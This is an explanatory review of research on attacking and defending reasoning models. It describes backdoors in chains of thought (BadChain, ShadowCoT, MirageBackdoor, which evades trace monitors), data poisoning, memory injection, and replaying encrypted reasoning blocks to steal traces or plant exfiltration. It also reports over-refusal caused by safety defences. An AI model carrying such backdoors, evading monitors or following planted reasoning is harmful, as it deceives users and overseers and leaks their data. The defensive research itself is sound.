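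The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 across six sets of reasoning problems. Earlier attacks, which used examples with a trigger and a wrong answer but no step linking them, succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what the phrase meant, it usually described the extra operation. If the examples lacked the step, it replied that the phrase had no significant role.

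BadChain requires control over the victim's prompt, including the question. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the question unchanged and uses triggers that occur in the model's own reasoning, such as an addition. The attacker publishes a customised chatbot with the backdoor hidden in its instructions, and a user can set it off with a normal question. The attack succeeded over 93.8% of the time on o1, without any retraining.

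### Training the error into the model

In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the model itself. They look for attention heads that focus on the words and symbols a task depends on, such as mathematical operators, and train an alternative version of these heads on fluent reasoning that contains a mistake. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for flawed traces that are coherent and hard to detect, and train it again on the traces that human reviewers keep.

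When a question is close enough in meaning to a trigger phrase, the system switches to the altered heads. It also shifts the model's activations and biases its word choices towards a wrong answer, slightly more with each token. A separate program compares the question with the trigger, so the victim apparently has to run the attacker's software as well as the altered weights.

The researchers tested ShadowCoT on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In their comparison with other attacks, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The 94.4% in the paper's summary is its best single result. Any wrong answer to a triggered question counted as a success, so the unmodified model, which got about 11% of questions wrong, would have scored roughly 11% without an attack.

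Zhao and colleagues say ShadowCoT recognizes and disrupts key reasoning steps, but they chose attention heads by what the heads attend to and didn't measure which steps determine the answer. In Mistral-7B, the share of traces that were wrong at a given step rose from 75.6% at step 1 to 91.2% at step 5. They interpret this as later steps being easier to corrupt, but the share would probably rise anyway, because an early error usually makes later steps wrong too. A separate analysis found that the first error most often occurred around step 4, which is hard to reconcile with three-quarters of traces already being wrong at step 1.

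Selecting heads did reduce the computation the attack needed. The attack changed about 0.15% of the model's parameters and succeeded 91.3% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 85.2% when the researchers trained all the attention layers. Retraining the whole model raised success to 93.1%, so an attacker with enough computing power doesn't need to know which heads matter.

Models usually recovered when von Recum and colleagues damaged a single reasoning step, but those models had learned to reason correctly, whereas a model with this kind of backdoor has learned to make the error and build on it.

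### Altered traces with correct answers

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models through public training data. Developers often train on shared collections of questions, reasoning traces and answers, and the most popular collection the paper lists has about 76,000 downloads a month. The attack alters 1% of the traces and leaves every question and answer unchanged, so checking the answers does not detect it.

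The attacker first produces reasoning on a target topic that contains the unwanted behaviour, such as recommending a product. A language model then works this reasoning into traces on other topics. For example, the reasoning for a chemistry problem might digress into protecting research data online and recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic.

In most of the experiments, the researchers altered ten of the 1,000 examples they used to train Qwen2.5-14B. For the programming test, they altered 200 of 20,000. They then asked the model 100 new questions on the target topic.

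| Subject of the altered examples | Intended behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Organic chemistry | Recommend a certain VPN | 69% |
| Organic chemistry | Teach that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | 43% |
| Organic chemistry | Claim that VPNs make users completely anonymous | 22% |
| Various programming tasks | Use an unverified software library in web-scraping code | 98% |

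The second and fourth rows show what the paper calls transfer between unrelated tasks. The model learns to bring up the VPN in answers to privacy questions, although no training question was about privacy and no training answer recommended a VPN. The traces in the altered examples do mention privacy, so the model isn't inferring a preference for a VPN from chemistry alone.

Planting a false concept in the model was harder than adding a recommendation, probably because the concept conflicted with what the model had already learned. Raising the limit on reasoning length didn't reliably protect the model. The attack's success rate for the false concept fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the error returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

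Training on the poisoned data also raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 78.0%, before any reasoning training, to 88.2%, which would encourage a developer to keep using the data. Scores were about the same whatever share of the traces was altered, so the improvement came from the reasoning data in general rather than from the alterations. After three more rounds of training on clean data, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 81%.

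### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

If a backdoor corrupts the reasoning, someone who reads the trace may notice. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model to reason correctly and then give the attacker's chosen answer. During training, the model also writes an assessment of whether the attack worked, but the deployed model stops before writing it.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack's average success rate ranged from 84% to 96% across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-5 rated 93% to 98% of the triggered traces as sound, about the same as without the trigger. A monitor that reads only the trace would therefore find almost no sign of the attack.

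The obvious defence is to check whether the answer follows from the trace. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, this check caught about 49% of the attacks on average, a higher share than it caught of two attacks that corrupt the reasoning. It caught 80% of attacks on multiple-choice questions about common sense but under 6% on grade-school mathematics, although they write that it works well on structured mathematics and less well on multiple-choice questions. The low figure for mathematics is surprising, since it should be easy to detect when a trace ends in one number and the answer gives another.

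The same paper shows how much the definition of success matters. Its version of BadChain, adapted for training, almost never succeeded, whereas BadChain succeeded 80.1% of the time in the ShadowCoT comparison. Zeng and colleagues counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success, while the ShadowCoT researchers counted any wrong answer. The two groups also trained different models.

### Reasoning that gets worse in stages

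*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that corrupts a model's reasoning before its answers. The model's behaviour depends on how many different triggers the user has mentioned so far, up to eight. At first, both the reasoning and the answer are correct. As the count rises, the model begins to leave out a necessary step and later includes a false one, but its answer is still right. In the last stage, the answer is wrong too.

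Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed this pattern closely. On average, they showed the intended behaviour 76% to 96% of the time in the second stage, 78% to 93% in the third and 92% to 99% in the last, depending on the task.

Here, reading a model's reasoning traces could give an early warning that checking its answers would miss. A monitor would have to look for missing steps as well as false ones. It would also have to track a user's conversation over time, because one weak trace looks like an ordinary lapse.

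The attack requires more access than most because the attacker must also control software that sits in front of the model. This software counts the triggers and adds a hidden marker for the current stage. The model has learned four behaviours and produces the one that matches the marker.

### False steps in an agent's memory

Some agents store past requests along with the reasoning they wrote in response. For a new task, they retrieve the most similar records and use them as examples. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can poison this memory just by sending requests, an attack they call MINJA.

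Suppose the attacker wants a question about patient A to bring up patient B's prescription. The agent would not normally connect the two patients, so the attacker introduces a false statement that links them, called a bridging step, such as a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The attacker's requests prompt the agent to write this step in its reasoning, which it then stores with the question. The attacker gradually removes the prompting from later requests, until the stored question looks like any other question about A. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and repeats the bridging step.

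On average, the agent produced the intended reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and the malicious reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' later questions.

| Agent and model | Malicious records stored | Later questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapped patients (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, swapped drugs (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
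| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4) | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4o) | 100% | 68.9% |

The memories in these tests were small, with 10 to 15 attack requests among 30 to 50 harmless ones. When the researchers increased the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped drugs and for shopping. The tests don't show how well the attack would work on a busy service, which might have many thousands of records.

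MINJA also depends on users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around separate memories by taking over the victim's account. That is much harder than sending a few requests, so separate memories would still stop most attackers.

The researchers also had GPT-4o screen incoming requests. A prompt written for the medical agents caught 261 of 270 malicious requests to them but none of those to the other agents. A general prompt caught 121 of 135 malicious requests in the swapped-drug test and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. In the swapped-patient test, it caught 123 of 135 but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. The researchers conclude that MINJA evades such defences, which seems too strong a claim for the swapped-drug test.

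### Attempts to detect planted steps

Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. In the ShadowCoT study, reasoning produced by BadChain had an average perplexity of 41.9 and ShadowCoT's own averaged 24.7, so attacks that train a model to write fluently are harder to detect by perplexity. Against Thought-Transfer, a perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the altered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

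Chaudhari and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace's consistency from 1 to 10. A threshold that wrongly rejected 14% of clean traces caught 41% of altered ones when the attacker had added the new material at the end, but only 18% when a language model had blended it in. In their dataset of 1,000 examples, that threshold would remove about 139 clean traces and, if the material was blended in, about two of the ten altered ones.

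Another method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model check its own reasoning for contradictions. It caught 48.3% of BadChain's outputs and 11.3% of ShadowCoT's. It was also the most effective of five defences against the staged attack, but it only reduced the last stage's success rate from 93% to 65%.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, look at how the prompt changes the probability of each token of the reasoning. If x is the prompt and rₜ the token at position t, they compute

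sₜ = ln P(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − ln P(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 0.8 with the prompt and 0.1 without it scores ln 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary reasoning also scores above zero at times, since a question about buttons makes the word "buttons" more likely. The detector therefore subtracts a constant k at each token and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

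It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. A planted step, such as an unexplained multiplication, should push the total up quickly because the model would hardly ever write it without the trigger and the altered examples.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model attacked with BadChain's phrase triggers, STAR's AUROC was between 0.989 and 1.000 on five sets of problems. Chain-of-Scrutiny scored between 0.83 and 0.996, and a perplexity filter scored between 0.42 and 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5. STAR needs only one extra pass through the finished reasoning, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

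Park and colleagues designed STAR for attacks that arrive in the prompt and tested it only on those. It might also work against MINJA, since the retrieved records are part of the prompt. A backdoor in the weights is harder to detect, because the altered model may assign the planted step a high probability even without the prompt. STAR would have little to detect in a MirageBackdoor trace, because the reasoning there is sound.

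## Defences that add safety steps or train recovery

A developer who knows where a model decides to refuse can try to add a safety step at that point, or train the model to abandon reasoning that has gone wrong. Researchers have built defences of both kinds, mostly for open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In the researchers' own tests, these defences make models much less likely to answer harmful requests. Several also make models refuse harmless requests. Other researchers retested three of the defences in 2026 and found that some of the gains did not carry over to other models.

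### The sentence after the restatement

Reasoning models usually begin a trace by restating the request. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the next sentence the key sentence because the model usually refuses if that sentence raises a safety concern and usually complies if the sentence starts on the task.

To check this pattern, the researchers read 30 responses to harmful requests from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 30 from a version with extra safety training. All 60 began with a restatement. A key sentence indicating the outcome followed in 26 of the original model's responses and in all 30 of the safety-trained version's. The original model sometimes considered safety at the start and answered anyway. The researchers labelled the responses by hand and did not resample them, so the key sentence may only reflect a decision the model had already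 made. Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments on opening sentences are better evidence that an early sentence can change the outcome.

Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the restatement often shows that the request is harmful. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on the safety-trained model, then asked that model and GPT-4o to judge each request from the restatement alone. The safety-trained model called 80.4% of the requests unsafe, although it had complied with all of them, and GPT-4o called 59.9% unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

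SafeKey adds two objectives to ordinary training on examples of safe reasoning. The first uses two simple classifiers that predict whether a request is harmful. One uses the model's average activations over the request and the restatement, and the other uses only those over the restatement. Training adjusts the model along with the classifiers, so that its activations indicate more clearly whether the request is harmful before it writes the key sentence. The developers discard the classifiers after training.

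The second objective hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement alone. A jailbreak disguises the request, and the restatement often strips the disguise away, so the model should learn to rely on the plainer version. The quantity that training reduces is

L = L(text) + 0.2 L(classifiers) + 0.2 L(hidden request)

where L(text) measures errors in predicting the example responses. The researchers add the last two terms only after 60% of the training, because they interfere with ordinary learning if they start earlier.

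| Model and test | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmful responses, average of six tests | 51.9% | 25.6% | 17.8% |
| 7B, harmful responses after a prefill | 66.1% | 29.8% | 16.5% |
| 7B, harmless requests answered | 94.4% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| 14B, harmful responses, average of six tests | 36.9% | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| 14B, harmful responses after a prefill | 48.8% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
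| 14B, harmless requests answered | 97.4% | 87.4% | 83.2% |

The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing about one in 18 of them to almost one in three, though Zhou and colleagues consider such requests rare in practice. SafeKey also helped little against jailbreaks spread over several messages, which still succeeded 31% to 40% of the time.

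Most of the improvement came from the classifiers. On their own, they lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 18.5%, while hiding the request lowered it only to 24.8%. Strengthening the signal before the key sentence therefore improved safety more than training the sentence itself. The signal's position also mattered, since applying a classifier to the whole response improved safety the least.

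### Interrupting a model that seems to have decided

Two other defences leave the weights alone and insert a sentence while the model is reasoning. They differ in how they choose the moment.

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeRemind, a defence that uses entropy. The researchers sorted passages from reasoning traces into questions about the request, safe text, harmful text and neutral text. Questions were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. They were also more likely than the other kinds of passage to lead directly to safe text. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before a question and between 1.45 and 1.55 before the other three kinds. The researchers infer that low entropy marks a point where the model has committed to a course and will stay on it unless something makes it reconsider.

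As the model writes, the algorithm computes the entropy of the next token at the end of each line. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the trace contains no reminder yet, the algorithm adds one, chosen at random from a fixed list of sentences that prompt the model to consider whether the request is safe. The model then continues from the reminder. Operators can allow more than one reminder per trace.

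The software intervenes when the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, which makes the entropy about 0.33, but not when two tokens are equally likely. The rule therefore checks whether entropy is low, not whether it has fallen. Low entropy shows only that one token is much more likely than the others, which may be because of grammar or formatting. The threshold is also far below all the averages that motivated it.

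On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeRemind raised the share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests from 53% to 90%. When the researchers added four jailbreak methods, 88% to 97% of responses were safe, compared with 44% to 68% without the defence. The model's score fell from 88.4% to 86.2% on mathematics and from 39.9% to 37.4% on graduate-level science. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%.

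Always inserting a reminder in the reasoning made every response to the harmful requests safe, but the model refused 31.6% of the harmless requests and scored only 79.6% on mathematics. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the entropy rule. But the rule may do less damage just because it intervenes less often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to insert the same number of reminders at random line breaks.

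The fixed reminders also worked better than ones the model wrote for each request, which made only 68% of responses safe. The model's reminders were often ambiguous because it based them on the harmful request, so they differed from the fixed ones in clarity as well as origin. That may be why this result seems to contradict the blackmail experiment, in which a model's own sentences had the most influence.

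ReasoningGuard uses attention instead of entropy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, look for an attention sink, a token that draws an unusually large share of attention from later tokens. They found that the sink near the start of a trace usually falls where the model stops restating the request and begins to work on it. The method has five steps:

1. The model begins its trace, and the software examines a window of at most 25 tokens.
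2. For each token in the window, the software averages the attention it receives from later tokens in the window, across all the attention heads in the last layer.
3. After the token with the highest average, the software inserts a fixed text that interrupts the reasoning, mentions the duty to avoid harm and asks whether to answer at all.
4. The model writes ten short continuations, and the software scores each by how much attention it pays to the inserted text.
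5. The software keeps the continuation with the highest score, and the model carries on from there.

The score of a continuation with B tokens is

score = (1/B) Σ γₜ aₜ

where aₜ is the attention that token t pays to the inserted text and γₜ is a weight that grows along the continuation. Suppose there are three tokens with weights 1, 2 and 3. Attention of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a score of 0.33, while 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.47. The method thus favours continuations in which the safety question still has influence at the end.

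Wang and colleagues tested the method on plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 46.4% to 4.6% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based DeepSeek model and from 41.8% to 5.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based one. The method was less effective than average against AutoRAN, the automated attack that uses cover stories. On a broader set of requests, it lowered AutoRAN's success rate from 84.1% to 70.5% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.0% to 52.3% on the 32-billion-parameter model.

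The evidence for where to insert the safety text is better here than for SafeRemind, because the researchers tried three positions in the Llama-based model's trace.

| Position of the inserted text | Harmful requests answered | Score for telling safe from unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 45% | 0.84 |
| After the attention sink | 16% | 0.81 |

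The score in the last column runs from 0 to 1. Inserting the text at the start made the model refuse too much, and inserting it after the first sentence let many harmful requests through. So moving the text by a few words can matter, although, judging from the percentages, the researchers seem to have used only about 44 harmful requests.

The content of the insertion also mattered. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, the harmfulness of the Llama-based model's answers averaged 2.60 with no insertion and 1.00 with the standard text. An irrelevant remark about a restaurant lowered it to 1.78, so some of the benefit may come from the interruption itself or from choosing among ten continuations. An instruction to disregard safety raised it to 3.04, so an attacker who can write in the trace can use the same position to make answers more harmful.

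ReasoningGuard slowed the generation of each token by 5% to 9%. Average scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 71.6% to 67.5% for the Qwen-based model, mostly because of lower mathematics scores, and from 70.2% to 68.1% for the Llama-based one. The share of safe requests that the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter model refused completely rose from 2% to 36%, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that the method avoids excessive refusal. For the three other DeepSeek models, this share rose from zero to between 6% and 8%.

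### Rewarding recovery from flawed reasoning

Models often recover from a planted error in mathematics without special training, but they are worse at recovering from unsafe reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) started other models' reasoning traces with the first 200 words of reasoning from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the small model's reasoning started with text from the larger one, its share rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

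The researchers blame the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own reasoning traces and earns reward for good final answers. Such a model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. Their method, RECAP, provides that practice by inserting flawed reasoning during training.

For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes the planted text, which begins to comply. For a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program), a model that refuses too readily writes the text, which argues for refusing. The reward depends only on the final response, so in both cases the model being trained usually has to depart from the planted text to earn it.

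The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The researchers planted up to 500 words in about half of the first two groups and nothing in the mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and the training compared them by computing

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If four attempts earn 1 and twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful attempt then scores about +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The calculation skips the planted words, so the model does not learn to write them.

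The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based DeepSeek model. The middle column is the same reinforcement learning without planted text.

| Test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe responses with unsafe reasoning planted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe responses to WildJailbreak attacks | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
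| Helpfulness on harmless XSTest requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

RECAP improved safety without increasing refusals, probably because it trains the model against both kinds of mistake, whereas a safety reminder pushes only towards refusal. It also made a 14-billion-parameter model safer, and that model's helpfulness score on XSTest was 96.8% with both RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning.

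The planted text had to be flawed for the training to work. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning before harmful requests, the model ended up less safe than with no planted text, apparently because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Planting flawed text in every harmful request also worked less well than planting it in only some, because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

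Peng and colleagues designed two attacks that assume the attacker knows about the defence. The first replaces the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. RECAP models still gave safe responses 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lets the model recover, then tells it to start again and reinserts the flawed reasoning. After three rounds, the RECAP model gave safe responses 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the comparison model.

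The researchers' explanation, that RECAP makes models reflect more often on their reasoning, does not fully account for the first of these results. A model that has to answer at once cannot reflect in its trace, so RECAP must also have taught the models to ignore unsafe reasoning when they write the answer.

Where the models could reason, those trained with RECAP expressed second thoughts more often. On WildJailbreak, without planted text, 74.2% of RECAP traces contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After planted text, only 31% of first self-reflections came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model was not just reacting to the point where the planted text ended.

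Both adaptive attacks reuse text from the same weak model. Neither searches for reasoning that a RECAP model is less likely to reject, so they are weaker than what a determined attacker could try. Attacks through the request were more successful. Against five jailbreaks that its training had not included, the RECAP model responded safely between 79% and 88% of the time.

### More safety reasoning for harder attacks

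Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that a model needs more safety reasoning when a request is more complicated. In their simplified mathematical model, a request x is an average of one harmful idea c₀ and k harmless ones:

x = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

The harmful idea makes up half of the request when k is 1 but only a tenth when k is 9. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. The proof applies to this idealized setting and gives no specific number for a real model.

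They also measured how much of a small Qwen3 model's reasoning concerned safety. As the attacks increased in complexity over three levels, their success rate rose from 9% to 36% and then 58%. When the model refused, safety took up 55% of its reasoning at the lowest level and 25% at the highest. When the attack succeeded, the shares were 27% and 6%. These figures fit the theory but don't establish the cause, because a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

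RAPO first trains a model to begin each trace with a paragraph about safety, which is more detailed for complicated requests. It then uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. For the first, a judge model rates the request's complexity and checks whether the paragraph has the right amount of detail for it. The second depends on whether the final response refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. On a DeepSeek model, RAPO reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 68.7% to 5.6%.

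### Whether the added reasoning is deliberation

These defences all assume that a model will make better decisions if it thinks about safety in its trace. Ri and colleagues, who had found that the outcome can largely be predicted from the first token of the trace, tested this assumption directly in June 2026.

The researchers looked for places where a trace swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, depending on the model. They cut the trace before and after each swing and sampled 100 final responses at both points. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the decision. In about three-quarters of cases, the outcome was already nearly certain before the swing. When a swing did have an effect, it almost always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation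 occurs but is rare.

The test may underestimate it because the model apparently had to answer straight after the cut, without reasoning further. Forcing immediate answers also led to undervaluing doubts and plans in the mathematics experiments. A fairer test would let the model finish its trace after each swing.

Ri and colleagues also retested several defences with 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, using some models that the defences' developers had not used. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of harmless requests refused, and lower is better for both.

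| Model | No defence | SafeRemind | SafeKey | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 56.3% / 28.0% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 71.0% / 19.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

None of the three improved both figures on any of these models. Ri and colleagues conclude that such defences mostly trade safety against helpfulness.

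That conclusion is a little too harsh, as a comparison with random refusal shows. If a defence replaced a random fraction q of a model's answers with refusals, the share of harmful requests answered would fall from A to A(1 − q), and the share of harmless requests refused would rise from R to R + (1 − R)q. To match RAPO's safety on Qwen3-8B, random refusal would need a q of about 0.60 and would refuse 62% of harmless requests. RAPO refused 35%, so it does help that model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On Phi-4-reasoning, however, SafeRemind refused 70.4% of harmless requests, more than the 57% that random refusal would have refused to achieve the same safety.

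SafeKey's safety gain therefore extends to Qwen3-8B but not to every reasoning model. It made gpt-oss-20b answer many more harmful requests, perhaps because the new examples displaced the reasoning about rules that OpenAI had trained into it. RAPO made both figures worse on gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4-reasoning, so the claim that its safety reasoning generalizes holds only for some models. SafeRemind reduced harmful answers on all four models in the retest, including Olmo-3-7B-Think, where they fell from 70.6% to 32.5%. It preserves usefulness, as claimed, for mathematics and science, but not for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

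The claim that inserted reminders make models deliberate has the least support. SafeRemind and two similar methods usually reduced the number of swings in the trace, sometimes by more than 90%. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can reach the right decision at once, without swinging. But it suggests that the reminders work mainly by setting the direction early, much as an attacker's planted sentence does.

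Ri and colleagues did not test ReasoningGuard or RECAP. RECAP's results are the hardest to explain as a simple trade of helpfulness for safety, because refusals of harmless requests did not rise in any of its developers' main tests. But the results come from one research group and three small models. The developers also counted how often the models wrote self-reflections, but those counts don't show that the self-reflection changed the models' decisions.

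### Noticing planted text and resisting it

A model trained with RECAP learns to reject bad reasoning regardless of who wrote it. A model might also protect itself by noticing that someone else wrote part of its turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmful text would have confused the results, because a model may reject it for its content alone.

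The researchers wrote 1,527 such questions and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way when the question was worded seven different ways. They then planted text arguing for the opposite answer, as unfinished reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Many commercial models don't let customers write in the real reasoning stage, so for those models the researchers put the imitation reasoning in the visible response.

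The researchers counted the model as resisting when its final answer departed from the planted position. To measure detection, they asked it afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing prefills, depending on the type, and never flagged text it had written itself. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of the planted reasoning. The lower figures came from a brief question that the model had to answer without reasoning, so they may greatly understate what it can detect.

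Detection and resistance often came apart. Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between them was only 0.08.

| Planted text, Claude Opus 4.5 | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Detecting a prefill and resisting it depend on different information. To detect one, a model has to judge whether the text resembles its own writing. To resist one, it only needs a preference strong enough to bring the continuation back to its usual answer. In controlled tests, a mismatch in style mainly affected detection, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected resistance. All eight models were much more likely to resist text that opposed their preference than text that agreed with it.

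The researchers asked the model about the planted text only after it had continued from that text, so whatever it concluded could not change its answer. The model may not consider who wrote the text until someone asks. In that case, better detection would protect a model only if it also learned to check for planted text while writing and to act on the result.

Detection was also less reliable in longer agent tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that 88% of planted transcripts of assistant misbehaviour were not its own, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of such behaviour from the model for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that nearly every programming transcript was not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in transcripts from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written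 the text. Its judgments changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags, and an attacker who carefully copied the model's format would leave no such clue.

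## Keeping outsiders out of the reasoning channel

The software around a model can stop planted text before the model has to judge it. A provider controls who can read a reasoning trace, who can write to one, and whether text from a customer or a web page can turn into a role tag. In mid-2026 these controls had large gaps, which providers have since narrowed.

### Reasoning in a sealed block

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide their models' full reasoning from customers, for reasons that Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Competitors can copy a model through distillation, and a student model learns more from reasoning traces than from answers. In an experiment the paper cites, a small Qwen model solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems after training on another model's answers, and 76.0% after training on rough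 reconstructions of its reasoning. Traces can also reveal private data, or harmful details that the model left out of its answer.

But a model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. To avoid storing that reasoning, the provider encrypts it and sends it to the customer's software as a block of text. The software returns the block with the next request, and the provider decrypts it and puts the reasoning back in the context. Each block also carries an authentication code, which the provider computes with a secret key. If anyone changes a character, the code no longer matches and the provider rejects the block.

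This design should prevent outsiders from reading the decisive steps in a trace or writing new ones. Customers also cannot resample, because they cannot cut an encrypted trace at a chosen sentence.

The summaries that customers see can omit the decisive step. On one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described the model working through the geometry. The full trace, which Panfilov and colleagues recovered, began with the model recognizing the problem and stating the correct answer. They report a considerable number of misleading summaries but give no rate.

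### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

The authentication code proved that the provider's model had written a block, but not that the block belonged to the current conversation. The cryptographer Matthew Green described this gap in May 2026, in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unmodified blocks that he took from one account and sent from another. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. When Green included the block from that session in another account's session, the number came up there unprompted. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

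Green could not get the models to reveal secrets they had been told to withhold. Panfilov and colleagues succeeded two months later because blocks were also valid across many models from the same provider. A strong model would refuse to reveal its reasoning, but a weaker one could read the strong model's block and write out the contents. However, no model outside the Fable 5 class could use Claude Fable 5's blocks. For 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. This suggests that the copies were mostly complete, although the researchers had no originals to compare them with.

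The same gap allowed outsiders to plant reasoning. They could not write a block themselves, but they could get a model to write one and then move it to another conversation. In a demonstration, the researchers told o4-mini to back up every presentation it worked on to an outside address, and saved the block containing its reasoning about this instruction. They placed the block in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

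In a longer test, researchers inserted a thought written by Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a recorded research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it uploaded its notes to the attacker after every change.

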